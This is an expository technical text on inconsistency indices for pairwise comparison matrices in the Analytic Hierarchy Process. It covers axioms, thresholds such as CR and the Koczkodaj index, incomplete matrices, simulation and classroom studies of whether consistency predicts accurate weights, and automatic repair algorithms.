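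The objection is reasonable, but the accuracy figures don't show that the new test is better. They measure agreement with labels that the clustering algorithm derived from the same reversals, so CR was bound to do worse. The simulated experts also behave oddly. When two options are almost equal, a simulated expert chooses from the five nearest values, 1 to 5, and is as likely to answer 5 as 1.

Many other indices have no threshold. Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024), in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties*, observe that this leaves the decision-maker to guess when to revise. They also mention comparisons that can't be revised because they come from outside data, such as sports results. For these, a threshold can only serve as a warning about the ranking.

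### What a good index should do

A threshold is of little use if the index behind it is poorly behaved, so researchers have proposed axioms, or properties that any reasonable index should have. In *Axiomatic properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2013) proposed five axioms and tested seven indices against them. In *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, Brunelli (2015) added a sixth and proved that the Koczkodaj index satisfies all six.

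| Axiom | What could happen without it | Indices known to fail |
|---|---|---|
| One score, and only that score, stands for perfect consistency | Two consistent matrices could score differently | none of the seven |
| The order of the options makes no difference | Renaming the options could change the score | none of the seven |
| Raising every answer to the same power above 1 never lowers the score | Stronger contradictions could look milder | harmonic index, Golden and Wang's index |
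| Moving one answer of a consistent matrix further from its consistent value never lowers the score | A larger error could look smaller | Barzilai's relative error, Ramík and Korviny's index |
| Small changes in the answers cause only small changes in the score | A nearly consistent matrix could score very badly | Barzilai's relative error |
| Asking how much worse each option is, instead of how much better, leaves the score alone | The wording of the question could change the score | not CI, GCI, Koczkodaj or Peláez-Lamata |

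The third axiom uses powers because raising every judgement to a power is the only continuous way to strengthen judgements that keeps every consistent matrix consistent. Brunelli and Fedrizzi show that the harmonic index violates this axiom on a matrix of four options. In the worst triad of that matrix, the direct and indirect comparisons differ by a factor of 4, and the harmonic index is 0.071. Squaring every judgement raises the index to 0.115. Raising every judgement to the fourth power lowers it to 0.057, although the comparisons in the worst triad then differ by a factor of 256.

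Barzilai's relative error fails because it divides the error by the size of the answers. Suppose an expert judges A to be 1.01 times B, B 1.01 times C, and C 1.01 times A. These answers are within about three per cent of perfect consistency, but the geometric-mean weights are all equal, so all the differences count as error and the relative error is 1, the worst possible score. If all three answers were exactly 1, the relative error would be 0.

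Ramík and Korviny's index is the largest gap between an answer and the ratio of the weights, multiplied by a constant. Brunelli and Fedrizzi take a consistent matrix with weights in the proportion 1 : 3 : 3 : 9 and alter the comparison of the first option with the last, which should be 1/9. If the answer is 1/2, the largest gap is 2.24. If the answer is 2, which is much further off, the largest gap is only 1.62, because the wrong answer also changes the weights, bringing their ratio closer to it.

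CI, GCI, the Peláez-Lamata index and the Koczkodaj index satisfy all these axioms. The axioms therefore rule out some odd candidates but don't help us choose among the four indices people mostly use.

For three options, the choice of index is already settled. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (Csató, 2019) first shows that the six axioms still admit a bad index. This index takes the gap between each answer and the value implied by the other two, does the same for the reciprocals, and adds up all the gaps. If an expert judges that A equals B, A is 3 times C and B is 2 times C, the index is 3.17. If C is replaced with half of C, the last two answers become 6 and 4 and the index rises to 5, although the expert's views on A and B conflict as much as before.

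Csató therefore adds two axioms. A triad $(x, y, z)$ lists the comparisons of A with B, A with C, and B with C. One axiom requires $(x, y, z)$ and $(kx, k^2y, kz)$ to get the same score, so that the score doesn't depend on whether "moderately more important" stands for 2 or for 3. The other requires $(1, y, z)$ and $(1, y/z, 1)$ to get the same score, so that when A and B are judged equal, the size of C doesn't affect the score.

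Together they reduce a triad to one number. Taking $k = 1/x$ turns $(x, y, z)$ into $(1,\ y/x^2,\ z/x)$, and the second axiom turns that into $(1,\ y/(xz),\ 1)$. The number $y/(xz)$ is the ratio of the direct comparison to the indirect one. By the axiom on wording, a ratio and its reciprocal score the same, and by the axiom on single answers, moving the ratio further from 1 never improves the score. Every index that satisfies these axioms must therefore rank triads by the measure called $t$ in the discussion of how the indices are related. Such indices start to disagree only when there are four or more options, because they then have to combine several triads.

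### Should one bad triad condemn a matrix?

In *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013), Koczkodaj and Szwarc propose axioms that require an index to be 0 for a consistent triad, to stay below 1, and not to fall when a triad gets worse. CI, GCI and the Peláez-Lamata index break the second requirement because they have no upper limit. *On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* also argues for an upper limit, because nobody can interpret a score of several hundred thousand. The missing limit matters less in practice, since the 1 to 9 scale restricts the scores. The worst triad on that scale has a $t$ of 729 and a CI of 3.56.

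The third requirement is harder to defend for a whole matrix. Pant and colleagues set out Brunelli's objections, which include a five-option matrix where worsening one triad improves others. Such a matrix is easy to build. Suppose the expert judges B equal to every other option and C equal to D, and rates A at 3 times C and D, C and D at 3 times E, and A at 2 times E. If the last answer changes from 2 to 3, the triad of A, B and E gets worse, because the comparisons with B imply that A equals E. But the comparisons with C and with D each imply that A is 9 times E, so the discrepancy in those two triads falls from a factor of 4.5 to 3. The Peláez-Lamata index falls from 1.13 to 0.93. Even the Koczkodaj index falls, from 0.778 to 0.667.

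*Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons Matrices Revisited* (Koczkodaj, 2015) adopts a cleaner condition, suggested by Szybowski, that no part of a matrix may score worse than the whole. The Koczkodaj index satisfies it because the index is a maximum over triads, and a part contains only some of the matrix's triads. An index that averages over triads can't satisfy it, because some part is usually worse than average.

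### A single 9 among equals

Suppose an expert compares $n$ options and judges every pair equal, except that A is preferred to Z by a factor of 9. Each of the other $n-2$ options forms a triad with A and Z in which the indirect comparison of A with Z is 1 and the direct one is 9. The Koczkodaj index is therefore 1 − 1/9, or 0.889, for any $n \ge 3$.

CI is easy to compute exactly. The matrix has only three different rows, so at most three of its eigenvalues differ from zero, and all terms of the characteristic polynomial after $c_3$ vanish. Each of the $n-2$ bad triads contributes $9 + 1/9 - 2 = 64/9$, which leaves

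$$\lambda^2(\lambda - n) = (n-2)\cdot\frac{64}{9}.$$

| Options | Bad triads | All triads | CI | CR | GCI | Koczkodaj |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.280 | 0.539 | 1.609 | 0.889 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.805 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.166 | 0.150 | 0.483 | 0.889 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 0.129 | 0.103 | 0.322 | 0.889 |
| 7 | 5 | 35 | 0.102 | 0.076 | 0.230 | 0.889 |
| 8 | 6 | 56 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.172 | 0.889 |
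| 9 | 7 | 84 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.134 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 8 | 120 | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.107 | 0.889 |

With six options, CR is just above its limit, and from seven options on the matrix passes. GCI is already below its limit of 0.37 at six options, because the logarithm gives large errors less weight. Under Saaty's original rule for CI, the matrix would pass from eight options on. These figures hold for any consistent matrix in which one answer is multiplied by nine, because all these indices depend only on the triads' ratios.

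A larger error only postpones the problem. If one answer is $x$ times too high, the equation above gives

$$CI < \frac{x + 1/x - 2}{n^2},$$

while the random index keeps rising with $n$. For any $x$ there is therefore a matrix large enough for the error to pass. Koczkodaj and Szwarc proved this and regard it as fatal for CI: as options are added, the number of badly inconsistent triads grows while the score falls.

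### The case for averaging

Averaging can be defended on the grounds that CI measures how noisy the expert's judgements are overall. With seven options, the expert has given 21 answers, and 20 of them agree perfectly, so a low score is right. The damage to the weights also shrinks as options are added. The geometric-mean weight of A is 2.08 times that of a middling option when there are three options, and 1.37 times when there are seven. Still, the one odd answer puts A first and Z last among options that are otherwise all equal.

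A strict rule for the worst triad would catch that answer, but it would also reject many matrices that were filled in honestly. Suppose nine options are all judged equal, except that one answer is 2 instead of 1, the smallest step the scale allows. CR is 0.004, but the Koczkodaj index is 0.5, well above the threshold of 1/3. The analyst would have to send the table back even though the other 35 answers agree.

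The limit of 1/3 is also more likely to reject a matrix with random errors when there are more options. Suppose an expert's answers are the true ratios multiplied by independent random errors, normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, with a typical size of 0.2. That is the level of error in the matrix of A to D, and it produces a CR of about 0.01. A single triad then exceeds the limit about 24 per cent of the time. Triads that share no comparison are independent, a fact that Rutka and Smarzewski use for their Steiner systems. With seven options there are seven such triads, and the chance that all of them pass is 0.76 to the seventh power, or 14 per cent. With nine options there are twelve, and the chance is under 4 per cent.

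The index also covers the remaining triads, so the true pass rates are even lower. With nine options, more than 96 per cent of such experts would fail, although almost all would easily pass Saaty's rule. Even with a typical error of only 10 per cent, at least a fifth would fail.

*On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* suggests, as a compromise, a weighted mix of an averaging index and a worst-triad index, with the analyst choosing the weights. But a mixed score is hard to interpret, because a middling value can come from general noise or from one gross error. It is more informative to report the worst triad separately from CR or GCI, which measure overall noise. A bad triad is then a reason to ask the expert to redo three comparisons, which takes much less work than rejecting the whole matrix.

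### Can one threshold serve every size?

Obata and Shiraishi (2026) use reduced matrices, which also help to locate a bad comparison, to judge whether an index is independent of matrix size. Deleting one of seven options leaves the matrix that the same expert would have produced for the other six, so they argue that the two matrices should be about equally consistent on average. They therefore call an index size-independent if a matrix's score equals the average score of its reduced versions, as it does with the Peláez-Lamata index.

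No useful index can satisfy both this criterion and Koczkodaj's condition that no part scores worse than the whole. If the whole's score is the average of its parts' scores and no part scores worse than the whole, all the parts must have the same score. But in the matrix with the single 9, deleting A or Z leaves a perfectly consistent matrix, while deleting any other option leaves an inconsistent one, so a useful index must give these parts different scores. An analyst therefore has to choose between an index whose scores mean the same thing for any number of options and one that always scores the whole at least as badly as its worst part.

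Obata and Shiraishi tested how close Saaty's indices come to meeting the criterion. They generated 3,000 random matrices for each size from four to seven options and compared each matrix with its reduced versions. CI was far from the criterion with four options and came closer as the number of options grew. CR was also off with four options but was close from five on, so dividing by the random index largely corrects for matrix size.

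The formulas explain this result, at least for mild contradictions. In that case, CI is about $(n-2)/(6n)$ times the Peláez-Lamata index. Dividing by the random index makes CR about 0.106 times the Peláez-Lamata index for three options, 0.094 times for four, and 0.089 to 0.090 times for five to ten. A CR of 0.1 therefore represents roughly the same average disagreement within triads for five options as for ten, but allows somewhat less for three. The nearly constant factor is also why one GCI limit of 0.37 can serve all sizes from five up.

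Whether the same average disagreement deserves the same verdict is a separate question, and here Rutka and Smarzewski (2026) offer another way to set a limit. They ask how likely a matrix filled in at random is to pass. For three options, with each answer drawn uniformly between 0 and $a$, the chance that the Koczkodaj index is at most $\varepsilon$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{4a}\left[\frac{3 + 2\ln(a\tau)}{\tau} - \tau\left(3 + 2\ln\frac{a}{\tau}\right)\right], \qquad \tau = 1-\varepsilon,$$

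as long as $a\tau$ is greater than 1. With $a = 9$ and the usual limit of 1/3, the result is 0.122, so about one random triad in eight passes. These random answers differ from Saaty's, since only one in nine falls below 1.

Rutka and Smarzewski use the formula to adjust the limit to the size of a panel. If $m$ experts take part, up to $mP$ of them could have answered at random and still passed, so the limit should be low enough to keep $mP$ below one. With three options, the limit of 1/3 is low enough for up to eight experts, but for 20 experts it would have to fall to about 0.15.

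More options have the opposite effect. For seven options, Rutka and Smarzewski's reduced index uses seven triads that share no comparison, so the chance of random answers passing is 0.122 to the seventh power, or about four in ten million. The chance is smaller still for the ordinary Koczkodaj index, which checks all 35 triads. The limit of 1/3 is therefore far stricter than it needs to be to stop random answers. According to the same formula, a limit of 0.8 would still stop about 99 per cent of them. It would also catch the single 9, which scores 0.889, and almost never reject the expert with typical errors of 0.2. A worst-triad limit that rises with the number of options would avoid many of the strict rule's rejections of such experts. However, random answers are only one kind of bad answer, and a limit of 0.8 lets through any single error of up to a factor of 5.

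### Thresholds when comparisons are missing

If the expert has skipped some questions, the random index has to be lower, as the calculation of CR showed. That calculation adjusts the index only for the number of missing comparisons. Ágoston and Csató (2026), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, show that the index should also depend on which comparisons are missing.

Their example has four options and two gaps. The expert says that A is 2 times B, B is 4 times C, C is 2 times D, and A is 5 times D, but doesn't compare A with C or B with D. The chain from A to D implies 16, against the stated 5. Filling the gaps to make the matrix as consistent as possible gives a CI of 0.0284. The random index for four options and two gaps, ignoring where the gaps are, is 0.306, which gives a CR of 0.093, and the matrix passes. But here the two gaps have no option in common, and the random index for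 that pattern is only 0.265. This raises the CR to 0.107, and the matrix fails.

With four options, two gaps can form only two patterns, and four answers on a 17-value scale make 83,521 possible matrices for each. Ágoston and Csató checked them all:

| | Gaps share no option | Gaps share an option |
|---|---|---|
| Random index for this pattern | 0.265 | 0.317 |
| Matrices that pass with the general index of 0.306 | 14,789 | 12,095 |
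| Matrices that pass with the pattern's own index | 13,633 | 12,343 |
| Share that pass with the pattern's own index | 16.3% | 14.8% |

The general index misclassifies 1,156 matrices of one pattern and 248 of the other. That is a small share, but in a survey the errors can all go in the same direction. Questionnaire designers now recommend fixed sets of questions, chosen to give weights close to those from a full matrix. Every expert then leaves the same comparisons blank, and the analyst applies the same slightly wrong threshold to every matrix.

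The effect of the pattern grows with the number of gaps and shrinks with the number of options. With five options and five gaps, the random index ranges from 0.172 to 0.226. It is lowest when the five remaining comparisons form a ring, so that each option appears in exactly two of them. Patterns that spread the comparisons evenly over the options tend to have the lowest random index and so need the strictest limit. Ágoston and Csató's explanation is that filling the gaps can't reduce the inconsistency of a triad that has no gap, and evenly spread patterns leave few such triads.

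Simulating every pattern would be slow for larger matrices, so a pattern's random index can also be approximated. The approximation starts from the general random index for the given number of gaps and adds 0.161 times the amount by which the pattern's spectral radius exceeds the average for that number of gaps. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that has a 1 for each comparison made and a 0 elsewhere. For one pattern with eight options and five gaps, the approximation gives 1.108 and the full simulation gives 1.117.

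These thresholds exist only for Saaty's index. Csató and Bozóki note that researchers have extended other indices to incomplete matrices, but usually without thresholds that are equally well established. Even with the right random index, a CR under 0.1 is weaker evidence against random answering when an expert skips more comparisons. With five options, about 1.2 per cent of random matrices pass when two comparisons are missing, and more than 10 per cent pass when five are missing.

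## Judging what the score says about accuracy

A matrix that passes its threshold contains answers that roughly agree with one another. Someone who relies on the weights wants to know how close they are to the truth or, in matters of taste, to what the expert really prefers. Grzybowski's *New results on inconsistency indices* (2015) distinguishes the inconsistency of the matrix from the trustworthiness of the expert, which depends on the number and size of the errors in the answers, and from the usefulness of the matrix for estimating weights. The usual view treats all three as one. Kułakowski and Talaga (2019), for example, write in *Inconsistency indices for incomplete pairwise comparisons matrices* that the trustworthiness of a ranking depends on the inconsistency of the data behind it. An index measures only the inconsistency of the matrix, so whether it can also be used to judge the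 expert and the weights depends on what kind of errors the expert makes.

### Errors that produce contradictions

The argument for trusting a low score starts from a simple model, in which each answer is the true ratio multiplied by an error:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{u_i}{u_j}\,\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here the $u$ are the true weights and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the error in comparing option $i$ with option $j$. Kazibudzki (2022), in *On estimation of priority vectors derived from inconsistent pairwise comparison matrices*, uses this model to simulate human judgement.

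If the errors are independent and their logarithms have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score estimates their size. The true ratios cancel in any triad, so $\ln r = \ln\varepsilon_{ij} + \ln\varepsilon_{jk} - \ln\varepsilon_{ik}$, which has variance $3\sigma^2$. GCI is one third of the average of $(\ln r)^2$, so its expected value is exactly $\sigma^2$. Larger errors therefore produce more contradiction on average.

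We can also use the model to estimate how accurate the weights are. The geometric mean method averages over each row, which cancels some of the errors, so the logarithm of the ratio of two weights has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. For the matrix of A to D, $\sigma$ is about 0.20, so the ratio of any two weights is typically within a factor of 1.15 of the true ratio. The weight of A is 1.68 times that of B, so under this model there is little reason to doubt that A comes first.

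This estimate is rough when there are few options. Four options leave only three surplus comparisons from which to estimate $\sigma$. If the errors follow a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.11 to 0.76. If $\sigma$ is at the upper end, a typical answer is off by a factor of 2.1, and the errors agreed only by luck. Nine options leave 28 surplus comparisons, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.35 times the estimate.

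### Errors that leave no trace

The model assumes that each comparison has its own separate error. To see what happens when errors are related, take the logarithm of every answer and split it in two:

$$\ln a_{ij} = (v_i - v_j) + \rho_{ij}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the logarithm of option $i$'s geometric-mean weight, and the remainder $\rho_{ij}$ is the logarithm of the corresponding entry in the error matrix. For A and B in the example, 0.693 = 0.520 + 0.173. The differences $v_i - v_j$ form a perfectly consistent matrix. *Computationally efficient orthogonalization for pairwise comparisons method* (2024) describes this matrix as the orthogonal projection of the expert's matrix, that is, the nearest consistent one. According to *Efficient tensor bases for pairwise comparisons* (2026), Fedrizzi, Brunelli and Caprila named matrices of such remainders "totally inconsistent". The split is standard enough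 that *Recursive Multilevel Decomposition of Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (2026) starts from it.

The weights depend only on the consistent part, and the scores depend only on the remainder. In a triad the $v$ terms cancel, so the Koczkodaj and Peláez-Lamata indices depend only on the $\rho$ terms. GCI is a scaled sum of the squares of the $\rho$ terms. Multiplying each answer $a_{ij}$ by $w_j/w_i$ turns the expert's matrix into the error matrix without changing the eigenvalues, so both matrices have the same CI. This is an example of rescaling, which means multiplying each entry $ij$ by a factor for option $i$ divided by a factor for option $j$. Rescaling changes the weights but leaves every contradiction as it was.

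Misjudging one option's worth by the same factor in every comparison is also a rescaling. Suppose the expert who compared the four bids A to D used to work for bidder B and unwittingly doubles B's worth each time. The answer for A against B falls from 2 to 1, B against C rises from 3 to 6, and B against D rises from 4 to 8.

| | Original answers | B doubled throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of A | 0.505 | 0.388 |
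| Weight of B | 0.300 | 0.462 |
| Weight of C | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Weight of D | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| CR | 0.0117 | 0.0117 |
| GCI | 0.0412 | 0.0412 |
| Peláez-Lamata | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Koczkodaj | 0.333 | 0.333 |

B now wins the contract, and all the indices are unchanged. They would also be unchanged if the second matrix were accurate and the expert had undervalued B in the first. Someone who wants B to win could make the same change deliberately, as the next section discusses.

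Many honest mistakes leave an expert's answers consistent but wrong. An expert may have outdated information about one option, or misunderstand the criterion and judge price instead of quality. An expert who exaggerates can also be consistent. If the true weights are in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1 and the expert squares every ratio, the answers fit 16 : 4 : 1 perfectly. Fedrizzi and Ferrari credit Temesi with introducing the distinction between a consistent matrix and an error-free one in 2011. Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues (2023), in *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP*, quote an older remark by Forman: "It is possible to be perfectly consistent but consistently wrong."

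The error model can include such mistakes. Give each option its own error, of typical size $\tau$ on the logarithmic scale, in addition to the separate error of each comparison. The variance of the logarithm of a weight ratio is then

$$2\tau^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

GCI still estimates only $\sigma^2$. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.2, the ratio of two weights among four options is typically off by a factor of 1.37, while a calculation from the score alone gives 1.15. Adding options shrinks only the error from $\sigma$, so a longer questionnaire doesn't reduce the error from $\tau$, which the score doesn't measure.

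Even when $\tau$ is zero, a low score is encouraging only because it suggests that the expert is one of the more careful ones. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the remainder is statistically independent of the error in the weights, because the two parts of the matrix are perpendicular. Among equally careful experts, those with low scores would therefore have weights no more accurate, on average, than those with high scores.

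### When one more error helps

Grzybowski gives an example in which an extra mistake brings the estimated weights closer to the true ones. Four options have true weights of 0.46, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.10. The expert says that option 1 weighs 3.14 times as much as option 2 (the true ratio is 1.84) and that option 3 weighs 4.147 times as much as option 4 (the true ratio is 1.9). The other answers are right or nearly so. In a second version, the expert also says that option 2 weighs 1.944 times as much as option 3 (the true ratio is 1.316).

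| | Two errors | Three errors |
|---|---|---|
| GCI | 0.148 | 0.255 |
| Average error of geometric-mean weights | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Average error of eigenvector weights | 0.034 | 0.026 |

Adding the extra error makes the score much worse but the geometric-mean weights a third more accurate. The two original errors make option 2's weight too low and option 3's too high, and the extra error moves both back towards their true values. Both versions have a GCI below the usual limit of 0.35 for four options, so both would pass.

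### What the simulations found

One example can't show how often this happens. Kazibudzki (2022) calls the belief that better consistency gives better weights the "most critical and purely heuristic assumption" about estimating weights. Several researchers have tested it by simulation. They invent true weights, distort the ratios between them, and compare the index with the error in the weights estimated from the distorted ratios.

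Kazibudzki (2016), in *Redefinition of triad's inconsistency*, follows a design by Grzybowski. The program draws random true weights for four options and computes their ratios. It multiplies one ratio, picked at random, by a large error between 2 and 4, and each of the others by a small error between 0.5 and 1.5. It then rounds the results to Saaty's scale and derives geometric-mean weights. Kazibudzki did this for 40,000 matrices and grouped them into 15 bands by an index that averages the logarithms of the triads' ratios. The table gives the lowest, a middle and the highest band, with the average absolute error per weight:

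| Mean index in band | Error exceeded by 90% of matrices | Median error | Error exceeded by 10% | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| 2.16 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| 4.27 | 0.021 | 0.061 | 0.135 | 0.071 |

More inconsistent matrices give worse weights on average, but the mean error less than doubles from the lowest band to the highest, while the index rises tenfold. Errors also overlap heavily between bands. A tenth of the matrices in the most consistent band have errors above 0.069, worse than the median in the least consistent band, and a tenth of those in the least consistent band have errors below 0.021, better than the median in the most consistent band.

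Kazibudzki reports rank correlations between 0.92 and 1 for this relationship, calculated from the 15 band averages. They show that the average error rises steadily from band to band, but they are weak evidence of how well the index predicts the error in a single matrix.

The 2022 study used a new index and more sizes. In 75,000 matrices with four to nine options, the mean absolute error rose from 0.018 in the most consistent band to 0.068 in the least consistent. A second set of 50,000 matrices, with three to six options, measured errors relative to the true weights. In its most consistent band, the average index was 0.00005, which is practically perfect consistency. The median matrix there had an average relative error of 9 per cent, but a tenth of the matrices had average relative errors above 58 per cent. By design, every simulated matrix contains one answer that was two to four times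 too high before rounding, and in this band the other errors or the rounding happened to hide it.

The results don't depend much on the exact shape of the error distribution. Starczewski (2016) tried different families of distributions and found that the choice of family had very little influence on the errors in the weights, while the parameters chosen had much more.

A more important limitation is that the simulated experts make a separate error in each comparison, and none of them overrates an option throughout. The link between consistency and accuracy would be weaker than in the simulations for real experts who also have biases about particular options.

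### What happens with real people

Checking accuracy with real people requires questions with known answers. Kadenko and Tsyganok (2019), in *Comparing Efficiency of Expert Data Aggregation Methods*, used seven figures with different numbers of coloured pixels. In 18 sessions, respondents compared the figures in pairs by how much of each was coloured. The researchers then combined the sessions in all 816 possible groups of three and compared two ways of deriving the weights.

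The ordinary method was the geometric mean, which averages over all the minimal sets of comparisons that link the options. The alternative gave more influence to the sets that agreed best with the rest of the answers. If agreement were a good guide to accuracy, the alternative should have done better.

| | Smallest error | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary geometric mean | 1.7% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
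| More influence for answers that agree | 2.9% | 13.0% | 38.4% |

The alternative method did slightly worse, but the difference means little because all 816 groups draw on the same 18 sessions. Kadenko and Tsyganok explain that when most comparisons are inaccurate but agree with one another, the result shifts towards them. The alternative method did better in their simulations, but those measured how stable the results were when the input changed.

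*Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment that measured how inconsistent honest people are. Each of 227 students in Budapest compared the areas of countries on an imaginary map, and compared summer houses by how much they liked them. Each comparison had its own page in a booklet, and the students were not allowed to turn back. Each of the 454 matrices covered four, six or eight options.

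| Options | CR, maps | CR, houses | Koczkodaj, maps | Koczkodaj, houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7% | 9.1% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.8% | 10.3% | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 1.4% | 12.6% | 0.56 | 0.88 |

With six options, these average CRs correspond to typical errors by a factor of about 1.2 for the maps and 1.9 for the houses. The order of the questions made no difference. The average student comparing six or eight houses exceeded Saaty's limit, and even on the maps the average Koczkodaj index for six countries was above 1/3.

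The gap between the tasks makes a score hard to interpret without knowing the subject. A CR of 8 per cent is ordinary for a matter of taste but poor for areas on a map. The answer format may also explain part of the gap. Students could say that one country was 1.3 times as large as another, but for the houses they used Saaty's scale, which has no value between 1 and 2.

Cavallo, Ishizaka and colleagues tested the effect of format in *Comparing inconsistency of Pairwise Comparison Matrices depending on entries*. They split 120 students into four groups of 30, which all compared the same universities and the same criteria for choosing one. One group stated ratios freely, one stated ratios on Saaty's scale, one stated differences, and one stated degrees of preference between 0 and 1. The students who stated differences were the least coherent, so scores from questionnaires with different formats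 are a poor basis for deciding which expert to trust.

In the Budapest experiment, the task with more consistent answers also gave more stable rankings. After 10 of the 15 comparisons among six options, 99 per cent of the countries were already in their final place. For the houses, the figure was between 65 and 83 per cent, depending on the place in the ranking. This supports the modest reading that the score indicates how much the ranking would change if the expert answered more questions of the same kind.

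A matrix can have a passing CR even when the expert's preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Bozóki and colleagues found 38 matrices with at least one such cycle, and ten of them had a CR below 10 per cent. *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) cites a simulation study which found that these cycles become more common among passing matrices as the number of options grows.

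### Scores after repair

When a matrix fails the consistency test, the analyst can ask the expert to reconsider or let software change the answers. Either way, the new score is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same score from unchanged answers, because GCI estimates the size of the expert's errors only if nobody has changed the answers to lower the score.

The decomposition shows that a score can improve without the weights becoming more accurate. Replacing every answer with the geometric mean of that answer and the ratio of the fitted weights halves every remainder $\rho_{ij}$ and leaves the consistent part unchanged. GCI therefore falls to a quarter of its value, while the geometric-mean weights stay the same. In the five-option matrix with the suspect 5, discussed earlier, this lowers CR from 0.17 to about 0.04, so the matrix now passes comfortably with the same weights.

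More selective repairs do change the weights, and can make them less accurate. Szybowski (2018), in *The reliability of data in pairwise comparison matrices*, proposes an algorithm that computes the eigenvector weights, replaces the answer that fits them worst with the ratio of the two corresponding weights, and repeats until CI is below a chosen limit. This works well if the worst-fitting answer is wrong. But suppose the true weights of options A, B, C and D are in the proportion 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and the expert doubles B's advantage over C and D but makes every other comparison correctly. The answers are then 2, 4 and 8 for A against B, C and D, 4 and 8 for B against C and D, and 2 for C against D.

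Two triads are inconsistent, and both include the comparison of A with B. The expert entered 2 for that comparison, but both indirect routes give 1. The Koczkodaj index is 0.5, so a strict analyst would send the matrix back. Any search for the odd answer would identify the comparison of A with B, and changing it to 1 makes the matrix perfectly consistent.

| | A | B | C | D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
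| True weights | 0.533 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.067 | |
| From the expert's answers | 0.494 | 0.350 | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| After the repair | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.077 |

The repair removed the only correct answer about B and almost doubled the average error. The search finds the answer that disagrees with the majority, so it identifies the wrong answer only when the majority is right. Szybowski similarly acknowledges that we can't expect good weights from the algorithm if most of the answers are unreliable.

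In matters of taste, the expert can at least judge the resulting ranking. Cavallo and colleagues describe an experiment by Linares (2009), *Are inconsistent decisions better?*, in which 18 students ranked cars with the AHP. An algorithm then removed the inconsistencies and produced a new ranking. Most of the students said that the new ranking did not represent their preferences better. A sample of 18 students is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the arithmetic.

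Bozóki and colleagues warn that automatic correction can replace the decision-maker's real preferences, and recommend making corrections only with that person's approval. Approval helps less if the software has already suggested the new value, because the expert may just accept it. If the expert instead answers the comparison again without a suggestion, the answer adds new information and the new score is more informative. A user who receives a revised matrix should therefore ask for the original answers, and ask how many changes were made and who proposed them.

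Perfect consistency should be questioned too. Only 5 of the 454 student matrices were perfectly consistent, and only 42 more could be made so by changing one or two answers, so honest inconsistency is usually spread over several answers. *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* remarks that a lack of inconsistency in subjective comparisons may be suspicious. A score of exactly zero on 28 comparisons of eight options is more likely to come from repair, or from an expert working backwards from a set of weights, than from unusually accurate judgement.

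### Whether the weights respect the expert's own ordering

A low score may not be enough to show that the weights represent what the expert said, whether or not the expert was right. Bana e Costa and Vansnick criticised the eigenvector method on this ground in 2008 and proposed two conditions that weights should meet. If the expert prefers one option to another, the preferred option should have the higher weight. If the expert states a stronger preference in one pair than in another, the ratio of the weights should be larger in the first pair.

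A matrix that passes can easily break the condition on preferences. Suppose an expert judges A to be twice as important as B and 3 times as important as each of C, D and E, judges B to be 6 times as important as each of C, D and E, and judges those three to be equal. The CR is 0.055. The geometric mean gives B a weight of 0.395 and A only 0.344, and the eigenvector also puts B first, so both methods reverse the expert's direct judgment of A against B.

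One can defend the weights here. The expert's other answers imply that B is twice as heavy as A, so no set of weights could respect every stated ordering, and three indirect comparisons outvoted one direct one. The stronger complaint concerns matrices where suitable weights exist and the method misses them. Suppose an expert makes these six comparisons among four options:

| Comparison | Expert's answer | Ratio of geometric-mean weights | Ratio for weights 20 : 15 : 5 : 1 |
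|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 9 | 12.7 | 20 |
| B and D | 8 | 8.1 | 15 |
| C and D | 5 | 3.50 | 5 |
| A and C | 4 | 3.63 | 4 |
| B and C | 3 | 2.3 | 3 |
| A and B | 2 | 1.6 | 1.33 |

The CR is 0.036. The expert said that C's lead over D is larger than A's lead over C, but both the geometric-mean weights and the eigenvector weights reverse this. The weights in the last column keep all six answers in order, but they put A at 20 times D when the expert said 9. Someone who needs only the order of the preferences may accept this discrepancy, but someone who multiplies the weights by a budget may not.

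The worst triad gives a guarantee here that an average can't give. With geometric-mean weights, the error of a comparison is the $n$-th root of a product of $n-2$ triad ratios. If $T$ is the largest value of $t$ among the triads, no answer can differ from the ratio of the weights by more than a factor of

$$T^{(n-2)/n}.$$

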